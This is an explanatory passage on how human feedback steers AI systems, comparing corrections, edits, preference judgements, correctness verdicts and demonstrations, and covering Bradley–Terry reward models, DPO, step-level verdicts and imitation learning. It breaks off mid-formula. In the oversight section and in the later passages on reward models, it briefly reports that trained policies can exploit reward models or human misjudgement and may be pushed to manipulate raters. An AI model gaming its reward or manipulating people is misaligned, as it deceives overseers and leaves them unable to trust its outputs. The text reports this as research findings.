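# Forms of human feedback for steering AI systems: corrections, preferences, verdicts and supplied answers

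## What can a person tell an AI system about its work?

Human feedback is information people give an AI system about its outputs, or about the outputs they want, to improve the system. Someone may rate a robot's attempt at a task, push the robot's arm onto a better path, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or write an answer for the chatbot to copy. These forms of feedback carry different information and require different things from the person.

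A manager asks an AI assistant to write and tell Tom Hale, a colleague of many years, that the next project meeting is on Thursday 12 March. The assistant writes, "Dear Mr Hale, I am writing to inform you that the project meeting will take place on Thursday 19 March." This draft is far too formal for Tom, and the date is a week late.

The manager might type "less formal". This is a directional correction, which gives the direction of a change but not its size. The assistant has to guess whether she wants "Dear Tom" or something closer to a text message, and the date stays wrong because she hasn't mentioned it. If she wrote "the meeting is a week earlier than that", she would be giving a magnitude correction, which gives both the direction and the size of the change. Tone is hard to correct this way because it has no units. A date can be corrected with only a direction, such as "earlier",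 but someone who knows that much usually knows the right date.

Or she could fix the email herself. She changes the greeting to "Hi Tom", deletes "I am writing to inform you that", changes 19 March to 12 March and sends it. This is an edit, a correction in which the person changes the output itself. It comes with no explanation, so the assistant has to work out what to learn from it. She probably wants "Hi Tom" in the next email to Tom as well, but the new date probably applies only to this one. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that drafts plans and emails and learns preferences from the user's changes. Its designers instructed the language model that reads the email edits to learn from changes to format and style and to ignore changes to content, such as specific dates.

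Suppose instead that the assistant shows her two drafts, the stiff one and a friendlier one, and asks which is better. Her answer is a preference judgement, a term that also covers ranking three or more outputs. Google AI Studio, a site for developers, occasionally shows users two responses to their prompt and asks them to vote for one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) counts comparisons and rankings among the most common types of feedback. They became the standard way to train chat models. If both of the manager's drafts say 19 March, the assistant learns nothing about the date from her choice.

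"This is wrong" is a correctness verdict, a judgement that one output, or one step of it, is right or wrong. The manager means the date, though the assistant can't tell that from her words. The phrase would be odd as a complaint about tone. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), a paper on simulating chat users, makes a similar distinction in its labels for what users do next. It labels a request to change style, length or focus "Amend" if the user doesn't claim that the assistant made a mistake, and a challenge to an error "Repair".

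Finally, she can ignore the draft and write her own email. If the system then uses her email as an example to imitate, the email is a demonstration. It might match her edited version word for word, but unlike an edit, a demonstration doesn't include the original draft.

Real products mix these forms. In an older version of Gmail's drafting tool, Google offered buttons called Formalize, Elaborate and Shorten, which are ready-made directions, along with Good suggestion and Bad suggestion, which are verdicts of a loose sort. (That menu had no button for making a draft less formal, so Tom's email would have needed another route.)

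### What the feedback changes

Typing "less formal" may get the manager a better draft today. Her remark can affect next week's draft only if the system keeps it or trains on it.

The policy is the rule a system uses to turn a situation into an output or action. It is usually a trained model. Here it takes in the manager's request and anything else the assistant knows, and produces a draft. Training changes the policy, so similar requests later lead to different drafts.

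Utility is a number for how good a draft is by the manager's own standards. A friendly email with the right date has high utility for her, but the system cannot see that number. Utility also changes with the situation. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) gives the example of a user who wants one thing from an email to a friend and another from an email to a colleague. There may not even be a fixed number to find, so utility is best treated as a useful simplification. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call roughly the same idea a "true reward function" and warn that it might not exist where people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent taste.

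Because nobody can give the system the utility directly, developers often substitute a reward model, which they train on human feedback to predict how good people would find an output. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that having people score everything the system does during training is usually impractical, because they would have to supply scores regularly and immediately, and would find it hard to keep them consistent. A reward model needs only a limited number of human judgements, and can then score as many new outputs as training requires. Training pushes the policy towards outputs that score well. This two-stage method is what people usually mean by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

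Developers can also use some feedback without a reward model. An edited email or a demonstration is already an example of what to do, so they can train the policy to reproduce it. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), which presents a tool for collecting several kinds of feedback, describes both options for corrections. Developers can use them on the policy directly, or turn each one into a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original.

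### Judging the work, or saying how to change it

The 2024 framework of Metz and colleagues is based on a survey of 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions. Two of those dimensions account for most of the differences among the manager's options.

Feedback can differ in intent. Evaluative feedback assesses how well the system is doing, while instructive feedback communicates what it should do. "This is wrong" evaluates the draft but leaves the assistant to work out how to fix it, whereas "less formal" indicates what to change. The framework also allows for other intents. Descriptive feedback can state a general rule, such as "emails to colleagues should sound friendly", and a person may also give feedback unintentionally, by grimacing at the screen.

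People often judge an AI system's work and say how to change it in the same remark. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that trains AI agents on the replies they get in use, gives the example of a user who says "you should have checked the file first". This remark contains both an evaluative signal (how good the output was) and a directive signal (how it should have been different). "Thanks, looks good" is evaluative but gives no direction. Even "less formal" is partly evaluative, because people rarely ask for changes to a draft they are happy with.

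The other dimension is whether feedback is relative or absolute. Relative feedback has to be interpreted by comparison with a particular output, usually one the system has just produced. If the manager says "less formal" about the stiff draft, "Hi Tom" may be all she wants, but if she says it about a draft that already opens with "Hi Tom", she wants something even more casual. Absolute feedback can be understood without reference to an output. For example, anyone can read the email she wrote from scratch and see what she wanted, without seeing the assistant's attempt.

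Metz and colleagues classify a verdict such as "This is wrong" as absolute feedback, because it judges a single draft and they reserve "relative" for feedback that explicitly compares one output with another. One could argue that a verdict is relative to the draft it judges, but the table follows their usage.

| Form | In the email case | Intent | Relation | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
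| Directional correction | "Less formal" | Instructs | Relative | Notice a fault and know which way is better |
| Magnitude correction | "A week earlier than that" | Instructs | Relative | Notice a fault and know the way and the distance |
| Edit | Changes the greeting and the date | Instructs | Relative | Notice a fault and produce the replacement |
| Preference judgement | Picks the friendlier of two drafts | Evaluates | Relative | Compare |
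| Correctness verdict | "This is wrong" | Evaluates | Absolute | Verify |
| Demonstration | Writes her own email | Instructs | Absolute | Produce the whole output |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes comparisons as the relative version of ratings, and corrections as the relative version of demonstrations. By its definition, a correction only has to be better than the original. Learning methods generally assume more of a demonstration, namely that it shows the best behaviour by the person's own standard. If the manager fixes Tom's email in ten seconds, a system can conclude that her version is better than his, but not that it is her ideal email.

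Edits are harder to classify than the table suggests. Feedback that gives only a direction was first developed for robots, and roboticists use the terms a little differently. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) uses "relative correction" only for feedback that gives the direction of the better action but not its size. When the teacher intervenes and supplies the action, that is an "absolute correction". By this usage an edit looks absolute, because it supplies the finished text. Both descriptions are fair, since an edit starts from what the system did, as a direction does, and ends with a usable answer, as a demonstration does.

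### What each role asks of the person

The manager will catch the wrong date only if she remembers the right one or looks it up, because nothing about "Thursday 19 March" looks wrong (the 19th is a Thursday). She can judge the tone as soon as she reads it. Every form of feedback requires a person to notice errors, but the forms differ in the point at which they require it.

To give a direction, the manager must notice that something is off and know which way is better, but she doesn't need to know where to stop. *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals* (2024), on robot navigation, says that the teacher must know how changes in the robot's actions affect its performance, but need not know exactly how to act. Similarly, the manager may be sure that the tone isn't right for Tom even if she can't say what the perfect tone would be.

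A person comparing two drafts can prefer one without being able to say what is wrong with the other. This is presumably why researchers use preferences when the people giving feedback lack expertise in the task, a use that *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) mentions in its survey of robot teaching. But choosing between whole drafts can force her to weigh unlike things. If one draft is friendly but has the wrong date, and the other is stiff but has the right one, she has to decide which fault matters more before she can answer. She doesn't have to make that decision to give a correction such as "less formal".

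A person who finds one wrong date in an email can justifiably say that the email is wrong, but her judgment that it is right is only as reliable as her check of everything in it that could be wrong. For a one-line email, that check takes a moment.

Producing an answer usually demands the most of a person. Kaufmann and colleagues rank the burden by how far the person takes part in making the output. Watching and judging is lightest, because it doesn't require any ability to do the task. Sharing in the work, for example by improving what the system has made, is more taxing, and generating the behaviour from nothing can be more demanding still. Sometimes it is impossible, as when a person can see that a many-jointed robot is moving badly but can't show it a better movement. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine,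 so even a competent demonstration can mislead.

Directional feedback is unusual on that scale, and attractive, because the manager who says "less formal" has given an instruction after only reading the draft, as a judge would. But knowing which way is better may not be easier than knowing which of two drafts is better, and this may well depend on the task. It seems easy for tone. For a legal argument or a long piece of code, a person might have a clear sense that version B beats version A but no idea how to improve either.

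Feedback also differs in who initiates it. A system that requests a comparison has already selected what the person should look at. People mostly offer corrections unprompted, and Metz and colleagues note that this takes more attention, because people must notice for themselves when to give feedback.

### Why the form matters for oversight

Feedback helps people oversee an AI system, both by showing them when it is doing something they would not want and by helping them change or stop it. The same click can alert a developer to a problem and serve as training data. Relativity, a software company, tells users of its AI assistant that it collects their thumbs up and thumbs down to monitor the quality of answers, identify recurring issues and improve the model. Google asks Gmail users to report a draft through its feedback buttons if the text is inaccurate or looks unsafe.

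Using the same kind of feedback to train and evaluate a system is convenient, but it means that one human blind spot can do damage twice. Suppose that many managers like friendly emails and few of them check the dates. Their feedback then trains the assistant to write friendly emails, with no pressure to get the dates right, and the company's record of user reactions shows that people are pleased. Kaufmann and colleagues list a sharper version of this worry among the open disputes about RLHF, which is that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, or have an incentive to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. Both can happen even when people give feedback carefully, because people reward what looks good to them and some faults don't show.

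Silence has the same problem. If the manager sends the email to Tom unchanged, a designer could reasonably treat that as approval, and Metz and colleagues mention that non-feedback can be read as silent agreement. She may have approved of the date, but more likely she never looked at it.

The form of feedback also affects how much developers can learn from it. If many users write "less formal", a developer learns what they dislike, but if many write "this is wrong", someone still has to open the drafts to find the errors. Users can also send only the feedback that the interface allows. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons but no comment box, the manager could report that she disliked the email to Tom, but the developer couldn't tell whether she meant the greeting or the date. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) studied ChatGPT's feedback features and concluded that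 their design amplifies some users' perspectives and concerns and marginalises others.

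## What does a system learn when a person picks the better of two answers?

When the manager picks the friendlier of two drafts to Tom, the system usually stores only her request, the draft she chose and the draft she turned down. Developers collect thousands of these records from many people and use them to change how a model writes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) introduced this kind of training, and Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to make language models better at following instructions.

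### From a choice to a trained policy

A model first writes two answers to the same prompt. Developers prefer to take both from a recent version of the model they are training. Models have different writing habits, and Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, explains that judgements on answers from a closely related model make training more robust.

A person then picks one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators did this for a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. They chose among six grades of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote their reasons. Three to five people judged most pairs, and 7,118 pairs remained after filtering.

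Next, the developers fit a reward model to the choices. They usually start with a language model and replace its final layer, so that it takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number instead of the next word. They then train this model until it tends to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones.

Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the policy against the reward model. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because a policy can learn to raise its reward-model score without giving better answers. An alternative called best-of-n saves compute by leaving the policy unchanged. The system writes, say, 64 answers and delivers the one with the highest score.

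### How choices become scores

People choose, but the reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(A) − r(B).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference between them, positive or negative, into a probability between 0 and 1.

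| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the reward model already scores the manager's chosen draft 1 point above the rejected one, training pushes the two scores apart only a little, because the model already gave her choice a 73% chance. If the model had scored the rejected draft 1 point higher instead, the push would be almost three times as strong.

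The system estimates the size of the gap from people's choices. If a hundred people compared the same two drafts and 73 chose the friendlier one, a gap of 1 would fit best. Real pairs get only a handful of judgements each, so the system estimates the gap mostly from similar comparisons elsewhere in the data.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the reward model. It builds on a known result about the last training step, in which the policy should earn a high reward without straying far from the starting model. The best possible policy for that goal gives each answer its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β sets how heavily straying counts.

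*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through the next step, which is to turn that relation around. If the reward determines the best policy, then the policy also determines the reward, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both drafts to Tom answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

gap = β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

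Here π is the probability of an answer under the policy being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. Developers put this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the policy directly until the recorded choices become probable. For example, if β is 0.5, a gap of 1 means the policy has shifted the odds between the two drafts by a factor of about 7.4 in favour of the chosen one.

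DPO removes the separate reward model and the round of reinforcement learning, but it gets the same information from the manager's choice, a difference between the two drafts. Its loss can fall even when both drafts become less likely, provided that the probability of the rejected draft falls by a larger factor.

### When both answers are bad

Suppose two drafts to Tom both have the right date, and their rewards are 5 for the friendly one and 4 for the stiff one. By the formula, 73% of people would pick the friendly draft. Now suppose both drafts give the wrong date, 19 March, which makes them nearly useless, and their rewards are −4 and −5. The gap is still 1, so 73% would still pick the friendly one. The system gets the same record in both cases, so the choice alone doesn't show it that the second pair was bad.

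*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that adding the same constant to the rewards of both answers to a prompt doesn't change the probability of choosing either one. The constant can differ from one prompt to the next, so a score of 3 for an email and 1 for a legal summary doesn't show that the email is better, or that either of them is good. Collecting more comparisons between answers to the same prompt doesn't resolve this.

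This does little harm when training only needs to make better answers to a prompt more likely than worse ones, but it matters if someone uses the score to decide whether an answer is good enough to send.

One remedy is to let people reject both answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, lets them vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million of these votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that about 17% were "both are bad". If those voters had been forced to pick one answer, their choices would not have shown that they thought both were bad.

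Developers don't always use this information when they have it. The HelpSteer2 annotators could mark "Neither response is valid", but Wang and colleagues excluded those labels from training. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a larger successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and removed every sample that even one annotator had marked this way. The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for such a label, so removing it is understandable, but doing so discards the cases where people found both answers unacceptable.

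Other researchers have changed the formula instead. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) adds an imaginary bad model with a score of zero, so that the formula gives a "both bad" vote a higher probability when both real models have low scores. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) treats rejecting every answer as one more option with a reward of zero. A positive reward then means the answer is probably acceptable for that prompt, which an ordinary reward model can't show.

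People's standard for an acceptable answer may change over time, however. Chen and colleagues studied only models whose versions never changed, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The rise in "both are bad" votes persisted when the researchers controlled for the kind of prompt and compared individual voters with themselves, so they conclude that people had become harder to please as AI improved. Comparisons held steady because picking the better answer doesn't require a standard of acceptability, but for the same reason they can't show when both answers are bad. The researchers suggest having people keep judging some unchanged models, so that developers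 can measure the drift and subtract it.

### What else a choice leaves out

The manager may have picked the friendlier draft for its greeting, its length or its lack of a stock phrase, and the system can't tell which from her choice alone. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), an ordinary reward model makes up for the missing reason by relying on patterns across many samples. If most of the preferred answers in the data are polite and detailed, the model may learn to reward politeness and detail even where they had nothing to do with the choice. A comment such as "less formal" would have identified the relevant quality directly.

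People can also be asked for their reasons, but using the reasons is harder than collecting them. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out an annotator's justification before naming the better response. It picked the better response in 88.1% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 90.0% for a version trained to name only the winner. This is only one, fairly crude way of using reasons, so the result doesn't show that reasons are worthless.

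A choice also applies to the whole answer. If a ten-paragraph report loses because of one false sentence, the choice counts against the other paragraphs too, and the system can learn that they were fine only from many more comparisons.

Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and may itself be wrong. The manager might have wanted a two-line text message, but she couldn't choose one if neither draft was one. A direction such as "shorter" doesn't have this limit, because a person can ask for something shorter than anything the system has produced.

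The strength of a preference is easier to recover. Wang and colleagues gave "much better" ratings three times the weight of "slightly better" ratings in training, and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 91.5% to 92.7%.

### What the formula assumes about mistakes

People sometimes pick the worse answer, and in the Bradley–Terry model the chance of this depends only on the gap in quality between the two answers. Mistakes are common when the answers are close and rare when they are far apart. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the formula above follows exactly if a person perceives how much better A is than B, plus some random noise, and picks A whenever the sum is positive. The noise must follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one.

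A comparison can be hard because the answers are about equally good or because one has a serious flaw that is difficult to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and points out that both produce votes near 50–50. The formula can't be quite right, because it treats every even split as a small gap in quality. This is a problem for oversight, since people most need the system to learn about well-hidden flaws.

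Hidden faults can reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, with numbers added, A is truly the best of three answers and C is the worst. People compare each pair equally often, and 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. The majority is right about every pair, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C, which puts B on top. C's faults are obvious next to B and hard to notice next to A, but the formula can't represent that, so B's big win over C counts as evidence that B is excellent. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not change the outcome.

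Preferences that run in circles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, would violate the assumption because no set of scores can reproduce them. In 15,001 decisive Arena votes, Xing found that circularity accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the voting odds, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. The effect is small, and differences in taste among voters could also cause it.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a clearer failure in 1.8 million votes. When people compared two versions of the same model, the log-odds of their votes were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that picked a winner, while the two models' results against other opponents implied 60.3%. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, so people can concentrate on those.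 Reward models often learn from two answers by the same policy, which are even more alike. Bakshi and colleagues suspect the same distortion there but didn't test for it.

A shared bias is harder to catch than either of these failures. If everyone leans towards confident, neatly formatted answers, the scores can fit the votes perfectly, and the reward model will score confidence and neat formatting as part of quality.

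### How good are the judgements?

Published figures for agreement between annotators vary widely, partly because researchers measure it at different stages. In HelpSteer2, the raw judgements had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged out to no preference. This raised agreement to 0.878. HelpSteer3 reports 0.89, also after filtering. Such figures describe the cleaned data well but greatly overstate how much the annotators originally agreed.

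Much of the disagreement between people comparing two answers arises when one calls a tie and the other picks a side. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. The five whose judgements the researchers kept agreed only moderately, but in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and the other chose an answer. When two people both chose an answer, they usually chose the same one. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas, reports a similar pattern. Two people gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they contradicted each other only 10% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs of chatbot answers.

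Experts also disagree about which answer is better. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed with each other about half the time. Among pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, which should be the easy ones, the two groups still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of cases. These disagreements didn't change the order of the six models in the dataset because errors on single items largely cancelled out, but a reward model learns from those single items.

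People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Ignoring ties, people who picked their usual favourite four times out of five would agree with themselves roughly 68% of the time. The sample is tiny, but participants judged answers to their own questions by their own taste, so lack of expertise can't explain the result.

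Asking for scores instead of choices can produce a different winner. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and side-by-side choices for the same answers, and the two conflicted in nearly 60% of 500 human comparisons. Most of the conflicts involved a tie under one method but not the other. Outright reversals made up 14%. In HelpSteer2, where annotators rated both answers just before comparing them, preferences and differences in rating had a correlation of 0.90.

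The conflict can still affect which training method looks better. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5's judgements to build two best-of-64 systems, one from ratings and one from comparisons, and had people evaluate the results. When the evaluators chose between answers side by side, the system built from comparisons improved on the base model by 11.2 points and the one built from ratings by 5.3. When the evaluators gave ratings, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5 points.

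Length and style may also sway people, though the evidence is less consistent than the reputation of these biases suggests. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue, measured a 12.9% bias towards longer responses among human judges and hardly any effect of order. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that two people preferred the version with headings and bold type in 57% of 60 verdicts, which could easily be chance. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that an assertive tone could win a side-by-side comparison between answers that got equal scores when rated separately, but its judges were language models.

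The way preferences are collected affects what a system learns from them. HelpSteer2 had no button for a tie, because the researchers wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. The judgements averaged out to zero in 22% of the samples, and the researchers left those out of training. Annotators also preferred the second response more often than the first (41.6% against 36.5%), perhaps because they had read it last or because stronger models had written more of the second responses. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one contractor mostly gave firm preferences, while those from another mostly gave slight ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two groups were trained differently, although the second group also had different prompts.

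### Are comparisons really easier?

Developers have two main arguments for comparisons. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give a score, and they can judge answers they couldn't have written.

There is decent evidence that comparing two things is easier than rating each one, at least if "easier" means that people do it more consistently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings in both ways. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the experts' agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher with comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers. One reason is that a generous expert may give a 4 where a strict one gives a 3, while choosing the better painting needs no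 shared scale. Comparisons also pick up finer differences. In HelpSteer2, when annotators had given two answers equal helpfulness ratings, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of the pairs.

Researchers have to measure effort separately from consistency, by recording time and workload. Zhao and colleagues still needed the painting experts' ratings, because the experts' comparisons couldn't establish where each painting belonged on the scale from 1 to 5.

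The second argument matters more for oversight, and studies of agreement can't settle it. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. That is plausible for poems and for the tone of an email, where the reader's reaction is most of what counts. People who can't write a legal brief could probably also pick the more readable of two briefs, and five of them might well agree, but the brief they picked might not have the sounder argument. To find out whether people can pick the sounder one, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer independently of what the judges think.

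## Is it easier to check an answer or to write one?

Researchers can use mathematics problems to compare checking an answer with writing one. They know the answers in advance, so they can tell whether a judgement is correct or just popular. The problems also suit both forms of absolute feedback, since a person can give a verdict on the system's solution or write a demonstration. Giving a verdict looks easier. If it is, people could keep overseeing AI systems on work they could no longer do themselves.

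### Learning from right and wrong

In the simplest scheme, the system writes many solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The program gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could check it. It also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning between the required markers.

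When no rule can check an answer, people can judge whether it is right, and developers can train a reward model on their verdicts. The reward model learns to output the probability p that an answer is right. Its training penalty is −log(p) if the person marks the answer right and −log(1 − p) if she marks it wrong. For an answer the model rates 90% likely to be right, the penalty is about 0.1 if she marks it right and 2.3 if she marks it wrong, so the model learns most from its confident mistakes.

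Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this probability is meaningful without comparison to another draft's. When both drafts to Tom give the wrong date, 19 March, the manager can mark both wrong, and the reward model can learn that neither should be sent. But she gives the same verdict to a good email with one wrong date as to a page of nonsense. Also, if every attempt at a hard problem fails, the verdicts provide no basis for favouring one attempt over another in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls rewards for final answers cheap and scalable but sparse.

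DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this training altogether, because its researchers had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

### Judging the result or each step

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. Anyone who marks only final answers will reward this faulty method in the first case.

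Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often this happens to language models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained models on primary-school maths problems using verdicts on final answers, verdicts on steps, or worked solutions to imitate. For the step verdicts, annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, then marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning either false information or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers labelled every earlier step correct, and the marked step and all later ones incorrect.

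A model that learned only from final-answer verdicts did about as well on final answers as one that imitated human-written solutions (23.5% wrong versus 22.3%), although the verdicts took much less human work. The quality of the reasoning differed more. Among problems with a correct final answer, the best model trained only on final answers still made a reasoning mistake in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a model that had imitated human solutions and then learned from verdicts on each step.

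These estimates are rough. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8% if one was enough. Step verdicts also weren't the only way to reduce reasoning mistakes. A model that first imitated human solutions and then trained against a reward model built from final-answer verdicts made reasoning mistakes in only 3.4% of cases. The scores from that kind of reward model matched the human step labels more closely than the final-answer labels it was trained on, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

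*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation. When the final result depends closely on whether the steps are right, as in arithmetic, a model can predict the result well only by keeping track of the steps. When the connection is loose, the model needn't learn anything about the steps. A business plan, for example, can succeed by luck or fail despite good reasoning.

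Step verdicts did better on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Each label was positive, negative or neutral, with neutral used for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. Their reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but lowering one step to 10% reduces the score to about 0.08. When the model chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it chose correctly for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

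The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which could have caused part of the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using their large reward model in place of human labellers, and the models trained on step verdicts still performed better.

They also argue that without an easily checked final answer, a person can establish that a solution is right only by looking for its first mistake and not finding one. If she does find one, she already knows where it is, so naming the faulty step takes almost no extra effort and is much more useful to the system than "wrong".

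This assumes that the work has steps, which Tom's email hardly does. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek dropped step rewards early in the project because its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also expected a policy to exploit any model that did the judging. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also describes step labels as costly and hard to define where intermediate correctness is ambiguous. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents a collection of annotated errors, leaves open whether models trained on mathematical steps can learn to find mistakes in medicine or law.

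Developers can save human labour by having a system finish a solution many times from a given step and labelling the step by how often it reaches the right answer. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these automatic labels can be worse than human ones. DeepSeek later turned to whole proofs, which have no final number to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to find faults in proofs, and a second check on whether the reported faults were real.

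The case for step verdicts is weaker in theory than in these experiments. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about what the data cover, learning from final results is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. It suggests that any gap in practice probably comes from the training algorithms. Still, for a 20-step solution, a factor of 20 or even 400 would count as polynomial, and would greatly increase the cost of annotation.

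### Learning by copying

When the manager writes her own email to Tom, the system can learn from it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the policy until her email becomes as probable as possible. A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of the whole email is a sum over its words:

log π(email | request) = Σ log π(word | request, earlier words)

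If the assistant gives "Hi" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, and then gives "Tom" 0.5, her greeting "Hi Tom" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Training might raise the two numbers to 0.8 and 0.9, which would raise the greeting's probability to 0.72. Uesato and colleagues trained their imitating models this way on the worked solutions.

The formula treats each word as something to reproduce, whether or not the manager cared about it. If she had typed 19 March by mistake, training would raise the probability of that date too. Her email also doesn't show which alternatives she would have accepted and which would have annoyed her.

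A system that perfectly copies a mediocre negotiator will be a mediocre negotiator, because imitation targets the demonstrator's own level of skill. Verdicts don't have this limit. If the manager can recognise a better email than she could write, training on her verdicts can push the system towards it. In the experiment on primary-school problems, the imitating model's error rate fell from 22.3% to 14.8% when a reward model built from final-answer verdicts helped to choose among its solutions, and to 12.7% with further training against such a reward model.

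### When small mistakes compound

Imitation has another weakness in tasks with many steps. Suppose the manager shows an AI agent how to arrange the project meeting by reading calendars, booking a room and sending invitations. She never opens the wrong calendar, so her demonstrations don't show what to do after opening it. If the agent makes that mistake, it is in an unfamiliar situation and is more likely to make another.

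An earlier result by Ross and Bagnell puts a limit on the damage, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (completely botched). Let ε be the average chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator's choice, measured in the situations that the demonstrator reaches. Then

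learner's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T²ε

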